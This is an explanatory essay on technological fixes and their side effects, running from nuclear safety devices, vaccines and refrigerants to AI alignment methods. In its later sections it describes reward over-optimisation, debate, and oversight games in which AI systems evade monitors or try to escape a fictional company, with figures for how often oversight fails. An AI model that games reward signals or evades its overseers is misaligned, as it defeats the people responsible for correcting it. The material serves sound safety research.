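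After an accident, engineers usually add alarms and backups. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that such precautions make a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. In a plant with 100 parts, one new safety device could interact with each of the 100. Nearly all of these interactions are harmless, but engineers may overlook one that isn't. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test of a safety measure, which was meant to use a slowing turbine to power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started.

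### The safety plate at Fermi 1

Liquid sodium cooled the reactor at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan. It entered at the bottom of the vessel, where a steel cone on the floor directed it up through the fuel. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, explains that engineers added zirconium plates to the cone late in construction as a safety upgrade. If the sodium stopped flowing, molten fuel would fall onto the cone, and the plates would help it spread out and cool, because zirconium melts at a higher temperature than steel. Touran (2022) dates the change to 1959.

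Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, describes six plates, each about a millimetre thick and held by three screws. At least one tore loose, and the sodium carried it up against the underside of the core, where it blocked the flow to some of the fuel. In June 1966 workers noticed that sodium was leaving some fuel assemblies 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected, and in August the difference was 40 to 47 per cent. They shut the reactor down and rearranged assemblies to even out the temperatures, but did not find the cause.

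On 5 October the operators raised the power, and two assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, records no abnormal release to the environment. Lochbaum reports that later experiments and calculations indicated that the plate had blocked about 97 per cent of the flow to the two assemblies. In early 1968 engineers identified the object in the vessel as one of the plates and removed it. They then had to find a way to remove the other five, and considered chiselling off the screw heads with a tool that reached down 40 feet. The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident.

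The engineers did not replace the plates, because they had concluded that the sodium could not stop flowing completely. If *p* is the yearly chance of the accident a safeguard is meant to prevent, *e* is the share of such accidents it prevents, and *q* is the yearly chance that it causes an equally bad one, the safeguard makes a plant safer only if *ep* is greater than *q*. At Fermi 1, *p* turned out to be practically zero, so the plates could only do harm. The repair consisted partly of removing equipment, although the engineers also installed a new instrument to detect malfunctions.

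The accident shows that a safety device can cause the damage it is meant to limit, but it fits the rest of Perrow's theory less well. The fault developed over months, and the thermometers showed it. Lochbaum thinks a proper investigation that summer could have prevented the melting.

### Organisations that avoid accidents

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, put more trust in good organisation. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people ran dangerous systems with few serious accidents. Crews trained constantly, treated small faults as warnings and let whoever saw a danger act at once. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. By their standards, the workers at Fermi 1 failed in June, well before the fuel melted.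 *High reliability organizations* contrasts Perrow with the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who addresses the same features of complex systems but is more confident about managing them.

The safety record of airlines supports the optimists. Airliners have become much more complex since 1970, but fatal accidents per flight have fallen by more than 90 per cent. Airlines also have millions of flights a year to learn from, whereas the operators of reactors and nuclear weapons have few serious accidents to study and cannot risk more. Perrow allowed for such differences. He thought people should keep flying and make it safer, but should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, an answer that does not depend on more technique.

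The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in the Cold War and found many more close calls than the public knew of. One involved a bomber that the Air Force kept circling near the base at Thule, Greenland, as a backup to the radar there that watched for Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether it was still there. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would in an attack. Sagan still concluded that the military performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

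### Why a fourth safeguard may hardly help

A backup, such as the spare aircraft for solar geoengineering, helps most if it fails independently of the thing it backs up. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* quotes Sagan on this condition. If three independent safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). A fourth such safeguard would reduce this to 0.01 per cent.

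Now suppose that 2 per cent of the time a single fault, such as a flood or a power cut, disables every safeguard at once. This is a common-cause failure. In the other 98 per cent of cases the safeguards fail independently as before. If *c* is the chance of the common cause, *p* is each safeguard's own chance of failing and *n* is the number of safeguards, then

chance that all fail = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

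With three safeguards this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent, 21 times the figure for independent ones.

| Safeguards | All independent | With a 2 per cent common cause | Independent, but each adds a 0.1 per cent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 0.50% |

Extra safeguards cannot bring the risk below 2 per cent while the common cause remains. Halving the chance of the common cause to 1 per cent, however, would reduce the risk with three safeguards to 1.1 per cent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the plant's backup generators. Putting some of them on higher ground would have helped more than adding others in the same basements. AI monitors may likewise share weaknesses if developers build them from similar models.

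When safeguards can fail from a common cause, adding another gives almost no extra protection. An additional safeguard can also do harm, as the last column of the table shows. Each safeguard in that column has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a failure by itself, as the plates did at Fermi 1, and beyond three safeguards the added risk outweighs the extra protection.

Sagan applied this reasoning to guards at American nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to add more of them. In 2004 he warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Any new guard might be working for thieves or terrorists. Guards may also pay less attention when they know others are watching. Three guards who each miss an intruder 25 per cent of the time will all miss him about 1.6 per cent of the time, while two careful guards who each miss him 10 per cent of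 the time will both miss him only 1 per cent of the time. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks, the effect that Peltzman claimed to find among drivers.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, can affect one another's performance, and thought the problem arose wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The common-cause problem made the system less secure and shirking made this worse, but overconfident managers did not cause a backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the best number of guards depends on how well a site screens them. If better screening cut the hazard in the last column of the table from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent per guard, a fourth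 guard would again be worth having, because it would reduce the risk from 0.13 to 0.05 per cent.

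## Fixes that ended a problem, and problems ended by stopping

A safeguard can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, but some remedies work so well that people forget the problem. Smallpox killed about two million people in 1967 and has killed nobody since 1978. The vaccine left behind no problem as serious as smallpox, so not every fix replaces one problem with another as bad.

### Three rules for a successful fix

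In December 2008 the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for recognising the problems that a technological fix can solve. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A dose of vaccine protects a child in a badly run clinic about as well as in a good one.
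2. People must be able to judge the result by fairly uncontroversial measures. Doctors, schools and insurers can then cooperate without sharing the same values.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had one since the 1790s, long before anyone understood immunity.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read. No method of teaching reading had become dominant for long, and they saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century. A reading method works only through a particular teacher and class, so helping children with better knowledge also depends on training, incentives and school organisation.

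Sarewitz and Nelson may have been too pessimistic about teaching children to read. Mississippi's ten-year-olds ranked 49th among American states in reading in 2013 and ninth in 2024, after the state trained teachers in phonics, sent coaches into weak schools and made the children who read worst repeat a year. Holding pupils back may account for part of the rise. But the improvement took thousands of people a decade of work, which is the difficulty Sarewitz and Nelson described.

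The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules as a screening step within a wider process of choosing technologies. That wider process is needed because the rules predict whether a fix will achieve its aim, but little about its other effects. Lead in petrol poisoned children, although it met all three rules. It stopped engines from knocking, drivers could hear the difference, and refiners only had to add it to a fuel they already made.

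Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, notes that success can weaken the second rule. The United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and none in 2000, so younger parents have never seen what the vaccine prevents. This can let a disease return, as measles did. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* attributes its return to people not using the vaccine, partly because measles had become too rare to worry them. The vaccine had prevented an estimated 20 million deaths between 2000 and 2015.

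### Why smallpox did not come back

In 1959 WHO resolved to eradicate smallpox, but progress was slow until it began a more intensive programme in 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) gives several reasons for the success. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return. It did not linger in people who recovered. The rash was easy to recognise, one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection, and even untrained workers could tell from the mark on the skin that the vaccination had worked.

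Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. If four-fifths of the population is immune, each patient infects one other person on average, and above that level the disease dies out. Smallpox vaccinators did not have to reach this level everywhere, because they could find each patient, isolate them and vaccinate the people around them. Polio infections are much harder to find, since fewer than one in 100 causes paralysis. The weakened live virus in the oral polio vaccine also occasionally regains the ability to paralyse, so the vaccine itself sometimes causes polio.

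Smallpox did not evolve to escape its vaccine the way bacteria evolve to survive antibiotics. One reason is that the virus copies its genes accurately and so changes slowly. Meyer and colleagues report that 47 samples from different parts of the world were closely related. The vaccine is also a whole live virus related to smallpox, so it trains the immune system to attack many proteins at once. A smallpox virus with one altered protein would still be vulnerable through the others, much as HIV with a mutation that resists one of three drugs is still vulnerable to the other two. Smallpox survivors had always been immune afterwards, so the virus had also faced similar immunity for centuries without evolving to escape it.

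The original vaccine was a liquid that spoiled within days in the heat. Industrial researchers replaced it with a freeze-dried version that lasted at least a month at 37 °C, an improvement that *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* calls immeasurably important in the field. This is an example of Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule, because the researchers improved a vaccine that already worked.

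Eradicating smallpox also ended the need for the vaccine, so countries stopped routine vaccination, which had killed about one in a million first-time recipients. But samples of the virus remain in one laboratory in Russia and one in the United States, and most people alive today have no immunity. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

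In 1996 WHO's member states resolved to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus by 1999, but they have kept postponing the destruction. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, they agreed in 2024 to keep the virus for research and plan to review the decision by 2029. WHO inspectors visited the American laboratory in April and May 2026. WHO noted in 2019 that scientists could re-create the virus, so destroying the stocks would no longer remove the danger entirely.

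This residual problem calls for guards, inspections, stored vaccine and new drugs, which Ellul would recognise as more technique. It is still much smaller than the disease was. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a release killed 20 million people once a century, the average would be 200,000 deaths a year, a tenth of the toll in 1967, so the ratio *r* would be 0.1.

### Salt and drinking water

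People who get too little iodine can develop goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, and a shortage during pregnancy can damage the child's brain. In parts of Michigan in the early 1920s, nearly four schoolchildren in ten had goitre. Salt makers began adding iodine in 1924, and by 1951 the share had fallen below 2 per cent. Families bought salt as before, so this is a fix in Weinberg's strict sense. Adding iodine costs a few cents per person a year.

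Iodised salt also harmed people at first. After years of deficiency, parts of the thyroid can stop responding to the body's controls and produce too much hormone once a person gets more iodine. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated in 2017 that this killed roughly 10,000 Americans, mostly older people, over about two decades. They also estimated that iodine raised intelligence by about 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter of the population, though they inferred this from the jobs the army gave its recruits. The deaths declined because people who grew up with enough iodine did not face the same risk.

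The soil still lacks iodine, however, so somebody has to keep adding it to salt. After the Soviet Union collapsed, much of its iodised salt production stopped, and goitre returned in several of the new countries. People who lost their iodised salt were about where they had been before they had it, because the deficiency had not grown worse in the meantime. Warming, by contrast, would keep growing while a layer of reflective particles masked it.

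Chlorine kills most of the germs in drinking water. Jersey City began adding it continuously in 1908, and other American cities soon followed. Between 1900 and 1940, American deaths from typhoid fell from about 31 to about 1 per 100,000 people. Filters, sewers and cleaner milk also helped, and economists disagree about how much. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half the fall in all deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the records and found a much smaller effect. Randomised trials in poorer countries are better evidence that treating water saves lives. Michael Kremer and colleagues pooled them and found that treatment cut young children's odds of dying by about a quarter.

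In 1974 the Dutch chemist Johannes Rook reported that chlorine reacts with decayed plant matter in water to form chloroform and similar compounds. Long exposure to them may cause bladder cancer. If it does, they account for about 5 per cent of bladder cancers in the European Union, according to a 2020 estimate. The United States limited them in 1979 and later tightened the limit. Waterworks can comply by removing more of the plant matter before adding chlorine.

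Water suppliers can also switch from chlorine to chloramine, a milder disinfectant. After Washington, D.C.'s supplier did so in 2000, the water began dissolving lead from old pipes, and some children drank dangerous amounts before the supplier added phosphate in 2004 to coat the metal. This fits Ellul's claim that one technical remedy leads to the need for another. But the later problems were smaller than the first. Typhoid and other waterborne diseases had threatened whole cities, while chlorine's by-products cause a modest number of cancers at most, and the lead problem was confined to homes with lead in their plumbing. The supplier has to add phosphate only until that plumbing is replaced.

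### Ozone and refrigerants

CFCs were themselves a fix. The American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were flammable or toxic. CFCs are neither, but they destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and later to phase them out. Countries have since ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

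Manufacturers turned to HFCs, which leave the ozone layer alone but trap heat. In 2016 governments limited these too, in the Kigali Amendment to the same treaty. Car air conditioning has gone through the whole sequence:

| Refrigerant in cars | Damages ozone? | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Yes | About 10,000 |
| HFC-134a | No | About 1,300 |
| HFO-1234yf | No | Below 1 |

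Changing from CFC-12 to HFC-134a cut the warming from each kilogram of refrigerant by nearly nine-tenths. Total warming from refrigerants could still have grown, because the world is buying far more refrigerators and air conditioners. Without controls, HFCs might have added 0.3 to 0.5 °C to global temperatures by 2100, but under the Kigali Amendment scientists expect them to add less than 0.1 °C. The newest refrigerant breaks down into an acid that persists in water. Present levels are low, according to most assessments, but the acid is accumulating, and European regulators are considering restrictions. Some manufacturers have returned to propane and carbon dioxide, which engineers can now handle more safely than they could in 1930.

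The ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, in large part because of the Montreal Protocol. The treaty required cuts before substitutes existed for many uses, threatened trade restrictions against countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries' costs. Many Americans also helped by giving up CFC spray cans in the 1970s, before the government banned most of them in 1978. The treaty still needs enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced the increase largely to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted.

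### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, pets, wild animals and sometimes people. A female usually mates only once. In the 1950s, scientists at the US Department of Agriculture found that they could breed huge numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them, so that most wild females mated with sterile males and produced no offspring.

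The entomologist Edward Knipling worked out the arithmetic. If there are *N* wild males and *S* equally attractive sterile ones, a female's chance of a fertile mating is *N*/(*N* + *S*). If each fertile female leaves *k* daughters, and as many sons, the next generation has

*kN* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

wild females. The table starts with a million wild females, takes *k* as 5, and compares two rates of release.

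| Generation | Wild females, 9 million sterile males each time | Wild females, 3 million sterile males each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

With nine million sterile males, the population disappears in the fifth generation, because each remaining female is less and less likely to mate with a fertile male. With three million, the wild flies increase. The dividing line is four sterile males for every wild one. The method therefore works very well for eliminating a small population but poorly for stopping a large one, and a modest shortage of sterile flies can make an otherwise successful release fail.

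According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), the USDA declared most of the United States free of the pest in 1966 and Texas in 1982. The campaign then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién, the narrow eastern end of Panama. Screwworms still live in South America, so officials kept releasing sterile flies in the Darién as a permanent barrier. Since 2012 this has cost the USDA about $20 million a year. The department has estimated the benefit to American livestock producers at around $900 million a year.

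The United States closed its own fly factories after eradication, and The Independent's *The US has a new center in Texas* reports that one plant in Panama then supplied the whole hemisphere. The barrier failed in 2023. No government has publicly explained why, but the Congressional Research Service lists several possible reasons. The number of cattle in the Darién had grown from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022, and materials for breeding the flies had become scarcer and lower in quality. Some researchers suspect that the factory strain had become worse at competing for mates after being bred in captivity for so long. In the formula, more cattle raise *N* and weaker males lower the effective *S*.

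The screwworm fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and a calf in Texas in June 2026. Announcing the Texas case, a USDA official said the government had managed to "buy time", the phrase Weinberg used for what fixes can do. Hot, dry weather held the outbreak back in late summer. By 29 November, 191 animals had been infested in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Americans reported more than 95,000 cases in 1972, when the eradication programme was still unfinished.

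Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reports that the plants in Panama and Mexico make about 200 million sterile flies a week, too few for the area now infested. When officials sent more to Arizona and New Mexico, Texas got fewer. A new Texas factory should open in April 2027 and is designed to make up to 300 million a week, but it will need time to reach full production. The USDA is also testing NovoFly, a genetically modified strain that produces only males. The new strain could double the useful supply, because half of the factories' effort now goes into females, which do nothing for the programme. Infobae's *Una plaga que Estados Unidos erradicó hace 60 años vuelve a instalarse* (2026) quotes an official who says the trials in Panama are going well.

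Between late 2023 and May 2026 the USDA committed about $1 billion in emergency money to the screwworm, mostly for the Texas factory. That would have paid for fifty years of the old barrier. No one knows whether a somewhat larger budget would have kept the screwworm out, but a second plant would have let officials respond sooner. The technology gave ranchers decades of relief, and the remedy for its failure is more of the same technology. But the sterile flies did not create the returning pest, and it will have to spread much further before it does as much damage as it did before the fly releases began.

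### Leaded petrol and other withdrawals

People can also end a technical problem by giving up the technology that causes it. Leaded petrol, often the first example given, is not a pure case of this.

Midgley discovered in 1921, before his work on refrigerants, that a small amount of a lead compound stopped engine knock. In the 1970s the American government required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, chiefly because lead ruined the catalytic converters on new cars. It also began limiting lead to protect health, and in 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the amount in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent within a year. The average level of lead in young American children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 1 today, though removing lead from paint and food cans also helped. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

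Removing lead from petrol required laws, because lead was a cheap way to raise the fuel's quality and refiners had little reason to remove it while their competitors kept it. But drivers did not have to drive less. Refiners changed how they processed oil and used other additives, while carmakers hardened the engine valves that lead had protected. One of the substitutes, MTBE, leaked from underground tanks and made drinking water smell of turpentine, and refiners largely replaced it with ethanol in the 2000s. Midgley's team had known in the 1920s that ethanol prevented knock. Judged by whether people gave something up, leaded petrol is mainly a case of a law forcing companies to use a better technique.

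The shoe-shop X-ray machine is a clearer case of a problem ended by stopping. In the early 1950s, about 10,000 American shops had machines that showed customers the bones of their feet inside a new shoe. The machines exposed children and shop assistants to radiation for almost no benefit. States began banning them in 1957, and by about 1970 they had nearly vanished. Shops didn't need a safer machine, because an assistant could check the fit by pressing a thumb against the toe of the shoe.

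Whaling shows that a substitute may not end a practice without a ban. Kerosene began replacing whale oil in lamps in the 1860s, yet whalers used faster ships and explosive harpoons to kill nearly three million whales in the twentieth century for margarine, soap and meat. Governments protected humpbacks in the 1960s and suspended nearly all commercial whaling from 1986. By then, whales had become scarce and vegetable oil was cheap, so most countries gave up little. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil have recovered from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000.

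The claim that only technique can solve technique's problems is therefore false as a general rule, even if bans and inspectors count as technique, because no new device replaced the X-ray machines or the whaling fleets. But abstention alone succeeded where people could easily do without the technology. People were not going to give up petrol or refrigeration, so engineers provided alternatives under pressure from governments.

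### Five questions to ask of a fix

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules help predict whether a fix will work, but they aren't enough to predict whether it will then need an endless series of further fixes. The cases from motorways to screwworms suggest five questions to ask about that.

1. **Does the target adapt?** Weeds and bacteria evolve, and smokers inhale harder, so a remedy can wear out with use. Engine knock and iodine-poor soil do not respond in this way.
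2. **Does the cause remain?** Vaccination against smallpox could stop because the virus no longer circulated. Iodised salt, sterile flies and reflective particles all need upkeep, which is most dangerous to neglect when the hidden problem has been growing.
3. **Does use grow with the fix?** Cleaner refrigerants can still cause more warming if people buy enough air conditioners, and 10,000 reactors need to be safer than 100.
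4. **Do the safeguards share failures?** Several barriers are worth little if one flood can disable them all, or if they all depend on flies from one factory.
5. **Can people measure success plainly?** Anyone can count goitres, whereas the machine that tested cigarettes recorded less tar than smokers inhaled. The measurement also has to cover harm outside the target. Drivers could hear that leaded petrol had stopped the knocking, but it took blood tests to find the lead.

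## Using AI systems to align and supervise AI systems

Nobody can count honest or helpful answers the way doctors could count goitres. Developers have no formula for honesty or helpfulness, so they train AI systems on a stand-in. At first they used people's opinions, and later, increasingly, the judgements of other AI systems. Each change dealt with a weakness in the earlier method but left others.

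### Human feedback and reward models

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This alone does not make it very useful, since it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore show people two of the model's answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

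1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

The predicted probability that a person will prefer the first of two answers is 50 per cent if the reward model scores them equally, 73 per cent if the first scores one point higher and 88 per cent if it scores two points higher. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

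But a reward model only imitates human judgement. If it slightly overrates long or confident answers, a model trained against it will produce answers longer and more confident than people want.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, used the smaller models' scores to select answers or to train a model to produce them, and then scored the results with the gold model.

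One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The larger *n* is, the further the chosen answers move from what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, *d*, as the square root of a standard statistical quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They found that true reward, meaning the gold model's score, follows

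true reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* is how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5. The gain falls to zero when *d* is 10, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than ones picked at random.

These round values illustrate the formula but aren't realistic, since a *d* of 5 would take about 200 billion answers to every prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where *d* is about 3.2, and quality had already peaked by then with small reward models. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the height of the peak is *α*²/(4*β*), so halving *β* doubles both. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but by this formula they only delay the decline. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked no better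 than stopping training early.

Some developers now train models directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, and correcting for answer length did not fix it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted the peak true reward as a constant plus a multiple of √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, so the reward grows very slowly as comparisons are added. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On the fitted curve, repeating the improvement over that range would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

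The decline isn't inevitable, however. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, for problems with checkable answers, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores. Suppose a model produces right and wrong answers equally often. The right answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. About 2.3 per cent of wrong answers then score above 4, compared with 0.13 per cent of right ones. Picking the highest-scoring of a few answers helps, but picking the highest-scoring of thousands nearly always selects a wrong one. If the wrong answers' scores were less spread out, taking more samples would keep helping.

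### AI feedback under written principles

Having people compare answers is slow and expensive, and they may have to read disturbing material. They also sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, which replaces people's judgements about harmful answers with an AI system's. A model criticises its own answer using a written principle, rewrites it, and learns from the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model.

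This greatly reduced the need for human labour. It also let outsiders read and debate the principles, which they cannot do with the unstated preferences of thousands of paid raters. But developers still trained against a reward model, so over-optimisation remained possible, and the AI judge could have its own blind spots. Some of the mistakes human raters make cancel out because the raters differ from one another, whereas a single model tends to repeat its mistakes.

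### Debate and nested oversight

Neither a person nor a similar AI system can easily judge work beyond their understanding. Methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws that an opponent points out but that the judge could not find alone. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

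Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the supervised system outgrows its supervisor. They had language models play four games, in each of which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In debate, a judge tries to pick the debater who is telling the truth.
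- In the code game, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw that the opponent has planted in a program.
- In the war game, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. They compared each model's rating for general ability with its rating in each game, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the code game, 9.4 per cent for the war game and 51.7 per cent for Debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent. All four rates fall as the gap widens.

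These figures are for the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one large jump, but every step has to succeed. The paper's formula shows when nesting is worthwhile. In the table, the total gap is 400 points and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability.

| Steps | Guard and opponent evenly matched at equal ability | Guard 400 points better at equal ability |
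|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Splitting the gap helps only if supervising is easier than evading supervision, so developers can try to choose tasks where it is. In debate on one set of questions, for example, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, stronger opponents gained more than stronger reviewers, though mainly because more of the flaws they planted worked, not because the flaws were better hidden.

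The games are simple, the researchers told the models to misbehave, and the models are now well behind the best. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems, but the way risk compounds over generations is harder to dismiss. If supervisors have a 90 per cent chance of success with each new generation, and a single failure is permanent, the chance that they have succeeded every time falls below half by the seventh generation.

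### The case for AI labour on safety

If people cannot supervise more capable systems with existing methods, they need better ones, perhaps quickly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) argues that AI systems should do much of this work. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help to build more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems that are safe enough to improve alignment, assess risks and make it easier to hold back when necessary. If AI labour speeds up only the first loop, while safety research has to wait for a small number of slow humans, he expects people to lose control unless they greatly restrain development. In 1971 Schwartz similarly argued that problems multiply faster than people can solve them.

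Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He thinks a pause would be most useful at that stage, because AI systems could use the extra time to do research. This is an answer to the main weakness in Weinberg's idea of buying time, which is that a fix does not make anyone work on the cause. But developers would have to stop just when their systems had become most valuable. Carlsmith grants that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink and promises to stop at the last moment.

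Others, including the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI labour will be too unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress by themselves, so the world probably needs a long pause first. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but he doubts that governments and companies would keep to a pause, and he thinks it foolish to give up such a powerful tool before trying hard to use it well.

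In a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that the answer depends partly on the kind of research. He is most hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and less hopeful about conceptual work, where the main test is whether people find an argument convincing after thinking about it.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

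By 2026 researchers were testing the idea. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a study in which its Claude models researched how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

The most detailed test came in August, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It covered ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents shared their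 results and continued for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against empty improvements:

- Each failure had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the progress on them. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third gives 40 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for an ordinary average, and no progress on one test gives zero.
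- The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions.
- A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.
- One further test for each failure stayed hidden from the agents.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to the hidden tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations, in which an auditing program tried to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

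For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

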